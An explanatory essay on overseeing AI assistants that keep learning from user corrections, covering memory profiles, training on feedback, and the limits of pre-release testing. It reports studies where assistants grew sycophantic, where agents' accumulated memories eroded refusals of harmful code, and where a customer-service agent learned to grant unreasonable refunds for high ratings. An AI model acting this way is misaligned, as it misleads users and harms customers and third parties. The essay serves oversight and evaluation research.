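# Can users oversee an AI assistant that keeps learning from their corrections?

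## What does an assistant learn from a correction, and what would overseeing it require?

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Assistants draft letters and answer questions, and newer ones also act in a person's email, calendar and other accounts. For a while, developers trained a model, put it through pre-deployment evaluation (tests that the developer or an outside evaluator runs before release), and then served the same model to everyone until the next version came out. Many assistants now store what their users tell them, condense it, or pass it on for further training, so an assistant may behave differently in December than it did when a user signed up in June. Learning after deployment is any lasting change in an assistant's behaviour caused by its use after release, whether the change is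 in stored text or in the model itself.

Much of this learning starts with a correction, which is anything a user does to tell the assistant that its output was wrong or unwanted. Complaints, edits, low ratings and repeated requests are all corrections.

Suppose a small business owner has her assistant draft emails to clients. One draft reads, "Your order should probably arrive by Friday, although this may still change." She shortens it to "Your order will arrive by Friday" and tells the assistant to stop hedging in client emails.

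A human secretary would mostly understand that the owner is tired of padding. But "probably" may not have been padding. If the courier had confirmed nothing, the word correctly signalled uncertainty, and the owner's instruction leaves unclear whether she wants it removed even then. It also leaves unclear whether the rule covers messages to suppliers or the assistant's answers to her own questions. How widely the assistant applies the instruction depends a good deal on where its software puts it. There are four possible places, two of which involve the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input.

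| Where the correction goes | What changes | Whose assistant changes |
|---|---|---|
| A saved note | A line of stored text | Hers |
| A profile rewritten in the background | A summary drawn from her past chats | Hers |
| Weights that serve one user | The model, in her copy only | Hers |
| Weights that many users share | The model | Everybody's |

The first three are personal learning, which changes only the assistant of the user who made the correction. The last is pooled learning, which changes a model that many users share.

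### Notes and profiles

Both text routes rely on memory, meaning text about the user or past work that the product stores between conversations and later gives back to the model. Memory changes the model's input and leaves its weights as they were.

The software can save a correction as a note, such as "no hedging in client emails". When the owner next asks for a draft, the software sends the note to the model with her request, much as if she had typed it again. OpenAI began testing this feature in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a user explains that she wants meeting notes with headlines, bullets and the action items at the bottom, and ChatGPT writes up later meetings in that form. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has also told users when it updates a memory.

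Notes of this kind are crude. In *Dreaming*, its June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory has developed, OpenAI says the system saved memories only during a conversation and needed strong cues to do so, such as an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. If the owner had silently deleted "probably" and sent the email, such a system would most likely have saved no note. Notes also become outdated. If she later takes on a client whose contract penalizes missed dates, the note will still apply, with no exception for that client.

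OpenAI addresses staleness with a process it calls dreaming. The first version arrived in April 2025 as a supplement to saved notes, and a more capable one began rolling out in June 2026. Between conversations, and without the user having to ask, a background process reviews many past chats and writes a current picture of the user for later conversations to draw on. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile in categories such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaces the earlier list of single facts.

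The first route kept the owner's correction as an instruction, but the second turns it into evidence about what kind of person she is, alongside the time she asked for a plain yes or no and the time she called an answer long-winded. The background process might reasonably sum all this up as "prefers direct, confident communication". She never said that, and because the summary leaves out the clients, it applies equally well to a question about her tax return. Amanda Caswell, a journalist at Tom's Guide, observes in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the profile rests partly on inference, and that a wrong inference is harder to spot than a wrong fact the user once stated, though it can shape every later answer.

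One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how much remembered preferences can shape an answer. A user who likes wildlife photography, quiet dinners and hotels with strong air conditioning asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. The sample answer builds the plan around wildlife parks, advises against Sentosa, a popular beach resort, and ranks the city's food markets last among its suggestions because of the user's seating preferences. It treats air conditioning as a "hard gate" when choosing a hotel. OpenAI presents this as a success, and for this traveller it may well be one. But the user had asked only for help planning the trip, and the remembered preferences narrowed the options before the user saw them.

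OpenAI scores its memory on whether the model carries facts forward, follows preferences, and keeps up with the passage of time. According to company figures reported by The Decoder, success at recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and the score for staying current from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent over the last year. These are large gains on the developer's own tests, but the newest system still failed on preferences in more than a quarter of the test cases, so the owner can expect some emails to still be hedged. All three scores measure how well the model uses what the user has said, so an assistant that dropped every "probably", warranted or not, could do very well on preferences.

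The profile also changes over time. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, what ChatGPT has gathered from past chats may change as the system revises what is worth keeping, and ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this seems likely to improve the response. The owner could therefore give her assistant the same request in March and in May and get a firmer email the second time, because the profile had gained a line, because it had lost one, or because the assistant consulted it on only one of the two occasions. Update opacity means being unable to tell why the current version of a system answers the same input differently from an earlier one. ChatGPT does show some of the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI says it may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

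If the emails get firmer month by month, that is drift, a gradual change in the assistant's behaviour that nobody decided on, measured against an earlier version or a stated standard. Without something to measure against, the owner can only rely on what she remembers of how the emails used to sound. The most direct comparison is with a snapshot, a saved copy of the assistant's memory or weights that someone can compare with the current one or restore.

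### Changing the model itself

Training the model on the owner's correction makes it write firmer emails without a note in its input. Researchers have long trained models on human feedback, but they typically collect that feedback for the purpose by asking people to rank pairs of answers or score them. In an ordinary chat, a person gives corrections like "no, shorter" instead of rankings.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model directly on users' corrections. When a user tells a model what was wrong with its answer, its second attempt is usually better, but the improvement normally ends with the conversation. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), makes the improvement permanent by using the model as its own teacher.

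It works as follows. Call the conversation up to and including the user's request *x*, the assistant's answer *y*, and the user's next message *o*. As it writes, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Once *o* has arrived, the software runs the same model over the same answer again, this time with *o* in the prompt, under a line that labels it as a future message from the user and asks the model to let it guide the answer. The model writes nothing new at this point. The software only records how likely each token of the old answer looks now, with the complaint in view, and compares that with how likely it looked before. For the token in position *i*, let *p* be the probability that the model gave it at the time of writing, and *q* the probability that the model gives it with *o* in the prompt. The comparison is

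$$A_i = \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "probably" had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote the email, and 0.03 once the owner's complaint is in the model's prompt. The ratio is 0.1 and its natural logarithm is about −2.3, so training pushes strongly against the word. "Friday" might go from 0.60 to 0.66, a log ratio of about +0.1, so training barely changes its probability. One complaint about the whole email therefore produces a separate training signal for each word.

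Training then adjusts the weights so that the model *without* the complaint behaves more like the model *with* it. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\right)$$

Here π is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, θ is its weights, and y with the subscript "<i" is all the tokens that came before. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The bar over the second π means that each training step holds the better-informed distribution fixed, so only the uninformed one changes. The resulting update raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to its *A*. The procedure needs no human labels and no separate model to grade the answers.

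The software computes the loss on client emails, but it adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else. The loss has no term that limits the change to client emails, so finding out how far the new firmness carries over to a question about medication requires testing the model.

There is also the matter of what such training aims at. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model takes in their messages, the values of *A* for all the tokens of an answer add up to

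$$\sum_i A_i = r(x, y) - \ln Z(x, y)$$

where *r* is the hidden reward that this user attaches to the answer and *Z* is a normalising term. To the extent that the assumptions hold, then, the method maximises whatever the person in the conversation rewards. Usually that is a better email. But a user can reward a confident delivery date over an accurate one, and the method has no independent access to the courier. Sycophancy is the usual word for the resulting fault: telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

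#### One user's weights

The team used simulated users to test personal learning. In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote summaries for a "user" who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. The trained model matched, and in places beat, a version of the model that had the user's full profile in its prompt. In another experiment, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. In a third, Qwen3-8B learned from 1,500 interactions with a user whose three compatible preferences were introduced in turn, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge. It learned the later preferences without losing the earlier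 ones.

Fifty exchanges is perhaps two weeks of client emails. If real users resemble simulated ones, weight training could adapt an assistant to a person about as fast as a new colleague would adapt. That assumption may not hold, because a simulated user has a fixed preference and states it consistently, while a business owner's preferences can vary with mood. The win rates also measure how well a summary fits a user's taste, so a concise, casual summary can win even if it is wrong.

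The same work includes a case close to the running example. A user asks for a formal, professional rewrite of an email, and the method assigns large negative values to "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". The researchers conclude that the model will write more formally when this user needs help with work emails in future, although the user asked about only one email.

The researchers also tested what happens when the user moves on without commenting on the answer, by following an email draft with a multiplication problem, 27 times 4. The values were close to zero across the draft, so a change of subject teaches the model almost nothing. Occasionally they were slightly positive, as if moving on were faint approval, which is relevant to the worry that training can reward errors nobody noticed.

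#### Weights that everyone shares

Pooled learning can use the same formula, but it differs in whose conversations train the model and who gets to use it. To test pooled learning, Kleine Buening and colleagues took real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection filtered for exchanges in which users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. They kept the 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up message, extracted about 50,000 triples of history, answer and reply, and trained four small open models on them.

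Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark in the main comparison. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests the general quality of answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. It also improved a little on knowledge questions, creative writing and a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained far more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1), but its score on the hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When the team replaced the filtered conversations with a random sample of ordinary ones, Qwen3-8B still gained slightly on the first two tests, but its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

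Other users' complaints can make a model better on average, even when the complaints are about another model's answers (the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4). The gains are mostly modest, and any losses may be in areas the complaints weren't about. Someone who uses an assistant only for mathematics, and has never corrected it, could get a slightly worse one because other people wanted their letters redone.

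Some other methods first convert the reply into a score, using a second model that reads the user's message and marks the answer up or down. The simplest version rates the whole answer as good, bad or neutral. This is easy to apply but imprecise, because a bad score for the owner's email counts against the greeting and the order number as well as the "probably". Finer versions score individual tokens. Another group of methods gives the model a hint about what went wrong, has it write an improved answer using the hint, and then trains it on that answer. The least promising option is to train on the logged answers unchanged, whether or not users complained about them. When the team tried this on Qwen3-4B as a check, the AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

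The researchers warn that their method does not by itself distinguish benign feedback from hostile feedback, and that a user who keeps rewarding evasive or misleading answers may get more of them. They suggest that adding principles to the hindsight prompt, which contains the user's reply, might help the model interpret feedback more critically.

### What the products do

OpenAI documents both text routes for ChatGPT. Users who have the option can switch between the older list of saved memories and the newer, continually updated summary. OpenAI also documents a pooled route, in much less detail. It says it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces. The help page doesn't describe the method,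 so outsiders can't tell from it whether the owner's complaint about hedging would become a training example, count toward an aggregate statistic, or go unused. But a correction on a personal account can take both routes, changing her own profile this week and, conceivably, everyone's model some months later.

Experiments provide good evidence that an assistant can learn through changes to its weights for one user, but so far there is little public evidence of consumer products doing this. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as context supplied to the model, not as a model trained for each person.

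Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, are harder to place. They run on its GPT-6 Astra model, each with its own computer in the cloud, and they keep working when the user is away. By 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company was offering them worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans and had turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. That announcement promises that dots "learn what matters to you, get things done your way". OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch text, goes further. It claims that dots learn continually from feedback, and that the longer someone works with one, the more it picks up of that person's preferences, way of thinking and standards for the work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* attributes the claim about learning from feedback to the company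 and does not vouch for it.

"Learn" in those sentences could mean any of the four routes. The features OpenAI has described more concretely look like stored text. Dots carry context from one channel to another, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. Alexander Embiricos, who heads OpenAI's product team for businesses, has also described a function called proactive research. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that a dot regularly reviews what it knows about the user, their earlier conversations and the resources it can reach, then proposes ways to be more useful. This resembles dreaming, with the addition of proposals to the user, and could work with or without changes to the weights. Users of dots can switch off the use of their conversations for training, which points to a pooled route here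 as well.

Some of what a user sees as her assistant learning may come from changes the developer made for everyone. Embiricos recalled that in early development his dot warned him of a meeting three minutes before it began, and said he hoped the timing would improve. If it does, the reason may be that an engineer changed a default for all users. Embiricos also said that people had criticized OpenAI because dots asked for permission too often, and that the company would adjust the settings. A user whose dot then stops asking could easily conclude that it has learned from her.

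The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that the main rival, Meta's Muse, had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Infobae notes that critics have objected to the profiles Muse builds of its users' relatives and friends. If the critics are right, Muse does at least some profiling of the second kind, and does it to people who have never had the chance to correct it.

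### What would count as overseeing it

The owner of the business is responsible for checking how her assistant has changed, whether or not she thinks of it that way. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) examines what such a job requires for high-risk AI systems, with the European Union's AI Act as its test case. The paper takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and it argues that a person can serve that purpose only if she has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For an ordinary user, these four conditions would mean roughly the following.

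- Power to intervene: she can stop the email before it goes out, and she can undo what the assistant took from her correction.
- Access to the relevant facts: she can find out that "Friday" was a guess, and that the assistant has stopped marking guesses.
- Self-control: she reads the fortieth draft as carefully as the first, including at six in the evening.
- Fitting intentions: she wants the emails to be right, even when a wrong one would please her or her client more.

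The standard is demanding, and it comes from a setting where an organisation can select overseers, train them and give them time for the work. The owner has to fit oversight around running her business, but the standard should not be lowered for her, because the risk to her clients is the same whoever does the checking.

The user's power to intervene shrinks from one route to the next. She can delete a saved note. She can also correct the summary of a profile, but it may not include everything the profile is based on, and the background process will keep rewriting the summary. If training has altered her own copy of the weights, she would need a snapshot from before the change or enough counter-corrections to train it back, because there is no line of text to delete. With shared weights, she can withhold her own conversations, but the next version of the model will still reflect corrections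 from millions of other people.

Giving the user more power does not solve the separate problem of her access to the facts. That problem depends on her detection probability, the chance that she notices an error when the assistant makes one. It is high for a misspelt name but may be very low for the error that her own instruction invites, because "Your order will arrive by Friday" looks the same on the screen whether or not the courier has confirmed the date. The word "probably" in the old draft was a warning, but she asked the assistant to remove it.

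## Why can tests before release not cover what the assistant becomes?

Suppose the developer had tested the owner's assistant before release for the fault that her correction invites. Testers gave the model 500 requests for delivery emails with unconfirmed dates, and 5 of the drafts presented the date as certain. By December, after six months of learning from the owner, her assistant does this most of the time. The developer's figure of 1 per cent can still be accurate, because it applies to the model as it was in the spring, with nothing in its memory.

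### What the test estimates

A pre-deployment evaluation takes one fixed model and a chosen set of inputs, and estimates how often the model fails on inputs of that kind. Write *f*(*x*; θ, *m*) for the answer that a model with weights θ and memory *m* gives to input *x*, and let ℓ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is then

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\, \theta_0, \varnothing)\big)$$

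where θ₀ is the weights at release and ∅ is an empty memory. For the delivery emails, *n* is 500 and the estimate is 0.01. Leaving the memory empty is common practice. As Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, point out, evaluations of sycophancy have often put their questions to a model that knows nothing about the user.

The owner would like to know something else, namely the failure rate of her own assistant, on her own requests, on the day she uses it:

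$$R_{u,t} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_u}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\, \theta_{u,t},\, m_{u,t})\big)\Big]$$

*u* is the user, *t* is the date, and *D* is the mix of requests the user makes. Test inputs have always differed from real ones, and testers can narrow that gap by choosing more varied inputs. But θ and *m* now also depend on the user and the date, and better inputs don't help with that.

Before release, testers cannot run the model on the notes that will make up the assistant's memory, because those notes do not exist yet. The owner will write them, mostly without meaning to, through corrections she has not yet had any reason to make.

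Her neighbour, a florist, starts with the same release of the assistant. After losing a customer over a late wedding order, he tells it never to promise a date. By December the two assistants would answer the same request in opposite ways, so testing one reveals little about the other.

Even a test of the owner's own assistant would soon be out of date. If someone tested it in September, the background process would keep rewriting her profile, and update opacity might prevent her from learning why October's drafts read differently.

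### The same problem in medicine

Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call change in a system over time "diachronic evolution" and difference between copies of it at the same moment "synchronic variation". They write about medical systems that keep learning in use, such as a program that predicts which outpatients will have to come back to hospital. They argue that the debate about regulating such systems had concentrated on change over time and underrated the difference between sites.

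Hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and staff habits, so copies of a product that learn from local data will diverge, until the same patient's data produces different outputs in two places. Because such a product changes over time, a regulator already has to keep monitoring it after approval. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that if copies also diverge, the regulator should monitor every copy. They expected the expense to discourage manufacturers, and they add that having more copies makes it more likely that one will go catastrophically wrong.

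A system can learn to make errors even from accurate data. Hatherley and Sparrow recall a system for predicting deaths that learned to class asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low risk, because its training data contained a true but misleading correlation. A system that learns in use could pick up a similar association after the regulator has approved the system.

Regulators had approved only "locked" systems, whose parameters the manufacturer fixes before use, when the US Food and Drug Administration was considering a compromise. The manufacturer would submit a protocol setting out in advance how its system would change, within what limits, and how the company would handle the risks. Critics objected that the proposal barely indicated how anyone would monitor the system, and that it even suggested manufacturers might do it themselves.

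Federated learning, a form of pooled learning, trains a shared model on data from many hospitals without moving the data, and it could remove the difference between sites. But Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a model that performs passably everywhere may serve particular groups of patients badly. Pooled learning would also make the owner's and the florist's assistants identical, though the owner and the florist want different things, and the shared model would still change with each update.

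Their argument is based on reasoning about how such systems learn, not on measurements, and it doesn't fully apply to assistants. A model that predicts hospital readmissions has one output, which the hospital can compare with which patients actually came back. An assistant can say almost anything, and each user has a separate copy.

### A billion profiles

If a memory records only 30 yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to hedge, write formally, or ask before sending, there are 2³⁰ possible profiles, or about a billion. No developer will test them all one by one. Real profiles are written in prose, so they can vary far more.

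But the count proves less than it seems to. Whether the assistant overstates a delivery date probably depends on a few of the 30 preferences, and hardly at all on whether the user likes wildlife photography. Suppose that no failure depends on more than three preferences at once. There are 4,060 ways to pick three preferences out of 30 and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 32,480 combinations to cover. Every profile covers 4,060 of them in one go, because it contains some setting of every trio. If testers draw *N* profiles at random, the chance that all of them miss a particular combination is (7/8)ᴺ, so the chance that they miss any combination at all is at most

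$$32{,}480 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{N}$$

This falls below 5 per cent at *N* = 101, so about a hundred random profiles would be enough for a task that seemed to need a billion.

For many behaviours I think this objection is simply right.

Testing profiles built from a list of 30 preferences requires testers to know which preferences matter and to ask each profile the right question. A rule against hedging, for example, does no harm until someone asks about an unconfirmed delivery. This method also treats a memory as a set of preferences that are each either present or absent. If a failure depends on one remembered incident, or on how a background process phrased a summary, testers have no such list to draw from. We therefore need experiments to find out how far test results carry over.

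### What a remembered user does to the answers

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The team condensed each student's chats into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the profile. They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which readers had decided that the person was in the wrong. A separate model, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 per cent of a sample.

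| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Estimated change with the user's chats | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

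Of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks the least sycophantic when tested without context. With the estimated effect of a memory profile added, it falls to fourth and GPT 5.1 moves into first. Anyone who relied on tests with an empty memory to pick one of these models for an assistant that remembers its user would have chosen badly.

The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied each profile, had more influence than the user's details. They also built the profiles by a simple method, because outside testers cannot access commercial memory features through the developers' programming interfaces. Developers have since replaced these models, and adding a profile did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

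Unlike advice about a quarrel, answers to factual questions can be checked against a correct answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which three models answered each question twice, once on its own and once after a natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer. All three were less accurate with the memory, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

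*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers from testing 18 models on 500 pairs of a stored memory and a question. Two hundred pairs tested whether a memory from one part of the user's life would distort an answer about another, much as the owner's taste for firm emails might affect an answer about medication. The median model failed on 53 per cent of these. Another 200 tested whether the model would defer to a user's belief or self-image stored in memory, and the median failure rate was about 97 per cent. The remaining 100 checked that models still used memories when they should.

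Those rates don't describe everyday use. The team searched for memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. It also gave each model three attempts at each question and counted a single bad answer as a failure. Switching the memories off reduced sycophancy substantially but didn't remove it, so some of it would occur anyway. The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. When the team swapped memories at random between test cases, failures of the first kind fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the particular memories caused most of them. Failure rates also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 failed on 4 per cent of the first set and 59 per cent of the second, while Gemini 3 Pro failed on 59.5 and 100 per cent.

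A developer that runs such tests can also act on the results, within limits. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but the failure rate on questions that required a memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. *Memadapter* (2026) presents a more selective method, which substantially reduced sycophancy on the same benchmark with every memory system tested.

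### What past successes do to an agent

An agent (an assistant that acts through software tools) can also store records of how it completed earlier jobs. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through a set of ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it drew from its attempts. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, even though its weights had not changed.

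That result came from one model, and a longer prompt might by itself make a model less careful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both doubts. Agents built on seven models gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks, yet all seven then carried out harmful requests more often. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o. In a further run, where GPT-4o's memory kept growing during use, the rate reached 51 per cent. When the researchers replaced the remembered experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 per cent, barely above the starting point.

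Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that most of the memories responsible were plain procedures, such as how to open something and put an object inside. A store of finished jobs has many examples of getting things done but few of stopping. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

Shao and colleagues also found a failure closer to the owner's situation, in which an agent learns from what pleased people. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten queries after every tenth round. It behaved stably until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The team also tested leading models, including GPT-5 and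 Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 cases with histories written by hand. The models often chose whatever had scored well before over the interests of the customer or the business, but none did so when the histories were removed.

The test was small, with only ten queries, and the team designed the written histories to be tempting. Still, the collapse at round 60 makes it harder to trust extrapolations from a good early record, because a tester who stopped at round 50 would have passed that agent.

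### When training changes the weights

The worry about changing a model's weights is older. Fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on new examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose examples partly removes a model's safety training, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts. Others then got the same result by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on primary-school arithmetic problems. When He and colleagues looked for the harmless examples that did the most damage, they found that these tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

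Later work has focused on the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews explanations including that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, and that its effects depend on a small part of the weights, which unrelated training can easily disturb. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, models still recognise harmful prompts but comply more readily. Zhao and colleagues saw much the same in agents whose weights had not changed, so storing what an assistant learns as text instead of in its weights does not avoid the problem.

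Safety may also decline less suddenly than in the refund case. Shao and colleagues followed two small models as they trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had generated, and their safety declined gradually, which at least gives a tester a trend to notice. In a related model, an extra round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had begun.

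These studies show that safety measured before a model is trained on users' corrections does not reliably predict its safety afterward. None of them trained a live consumer product this way, so they don't show how much safety such a product would lose if its developer were watching for the loss.

### Shifts that almost any history produces

Some changes are easier to test for than these. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions, mostly programming, from 29 donors. They took snapshots at several points in each session and asked a model an unrelated question from each snapshot, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model will typically answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but may well answer "Python" after hours of debugging. The team scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept the usual manner of an assistant,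 and compared it with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. When they replayed one long session to 23 models, 17 moved away from that manner by at least 0.30 points.

A stated fondness for Python is not a safety failure. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but two judges taken together found almost none. Some consequences were visible without a judge. Several older Anthropic models started adding explanations when asked for only a single command. An extension from September 2026 found a shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so newer models differ as much as older ones did.

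Ding and colleagues call this persona drift, but in most of their data the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work produced about as large a shift as the original session. If almost any real history causes a change, testers can detect it using a history from elsewhere. But the refund rule and the owner's trouble with "probably" each depend on a particular event, which such a history could miss.

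### Testing the way the assistant learns

The best reply to the argument so far is that a developer can test the process that will produce the owner's December assistant, even though it cannot test that assistant in the spring. It could simulate several thousand users, have each one correct a copy of the assistant over several months of simulated use, and run the safety and accuracy tests on the resulting copies. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the general principle that testers should check safety when an update takes effect and again when the agent reuses what it has stored.

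Parts of this approach already exist. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on simulated users, and Shao and colleagues' customer-service run is a simulated history. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models with and without accumulated memory. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user, and the failure rates stayed close to those for single questions. This suggests that some short tests are good substitutes for longer ones. If a developer also published limits on how far its assistant may change, similar to the protocols proposed for medical systems, simulated histories could be used to check whether the assistant stays within them.

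Suppose the developer runs 3,000 independent histories and finds no failures. If the true share of histories that end in failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

so the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. It makes no difference to the calculation whether the assistant has a thousand users or a billion, provided they resemble the simulated ones. That is an impressive return on 3,000 runs. For an assistant with a billion users, though, 0.1 per cent is a million people, and a clean result would not rule out that many failures.

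The bound is also easy to overstate. If 3,000 histories come from one language model working through 50 character sketches, they are not independent, and the effective number may be far smaller. If the automated judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. The result also covers only the length of time simulated, and it depends on what the histories contain. Jain and colleagues found that stand-in conversations with no personal details raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 9 points, while profiles of real people raised it by 45.

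The hardest condition to meet is that the simulated users resemble the real ones. Developers can base them on past conversations, but people will use a new assistant in ways that those conversations don't contain, and some will correct it in ways nobody thought to simulate. If one user in fifty does so, that is 20 million people in a population of a billion, and the 3,000 clean runs place no limit on the failure rate within that group.

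## What can users see that testers cannot?

The business owner has information about her assistant's answers that no tester has. She knows what she meant by "stop hedging". She can ring the courier to check a delivery date, and if the parcel doesn't arrive on Friday, she will hear about it from the client. She also uses the assistant every working day, so she sees how it behaves after each change to her profile. If one user in fifty corrects an assistant in a way that no developer thought to simulate, those users are at least there to see the results.

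She can read all of this without asking anyone's permission. An outside evaluator would need her clients' names, addresses and grievances to judge the same emails. Restrictions on such private information can hinder an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on a run of poor answers from its Claude models, explains that privacy controls limit when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially unreported ones, and that this kept the engineers from seeing exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

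### When the user's verdict is the standard

The argument from autonomy is that in matters of taste and personal priority, the user's verdict is the standard. Whether the owner's emails should open with "Hi Raj" or "Dear Mr Patel" depends on how she wants to address her clients. If she prefers "Hi Raj", an evaluator who marked it as too casual would be wrong about her assistant. The function ℓ, which marks an answer as a failure or a success, then differs from user to user, and testers can't compute it without asking each user.

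People differ even on questions that sound less personal, such as which online comments are toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people on this question for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A developer that tests against one average standard will therefore misjudge what many of its users want.

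But the argument doesn't cover when the courier will deliver the parcel. The owner decides how the email sounds, so her approval of a draft settles the greeting, but she can be wrong about the delivery date, and her approval doesn't make it any more certain. The client who arranges to be at home on Friday also has an interest in the date, which the owner can't waive on his behalf.

### An experiment with users as testers

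In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied what happens when only one user can say whether a classifier works. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as an email filter sorts messages into folders. Some classifiers keep learning from their user, so they may sort the same message differently from one week to the next.

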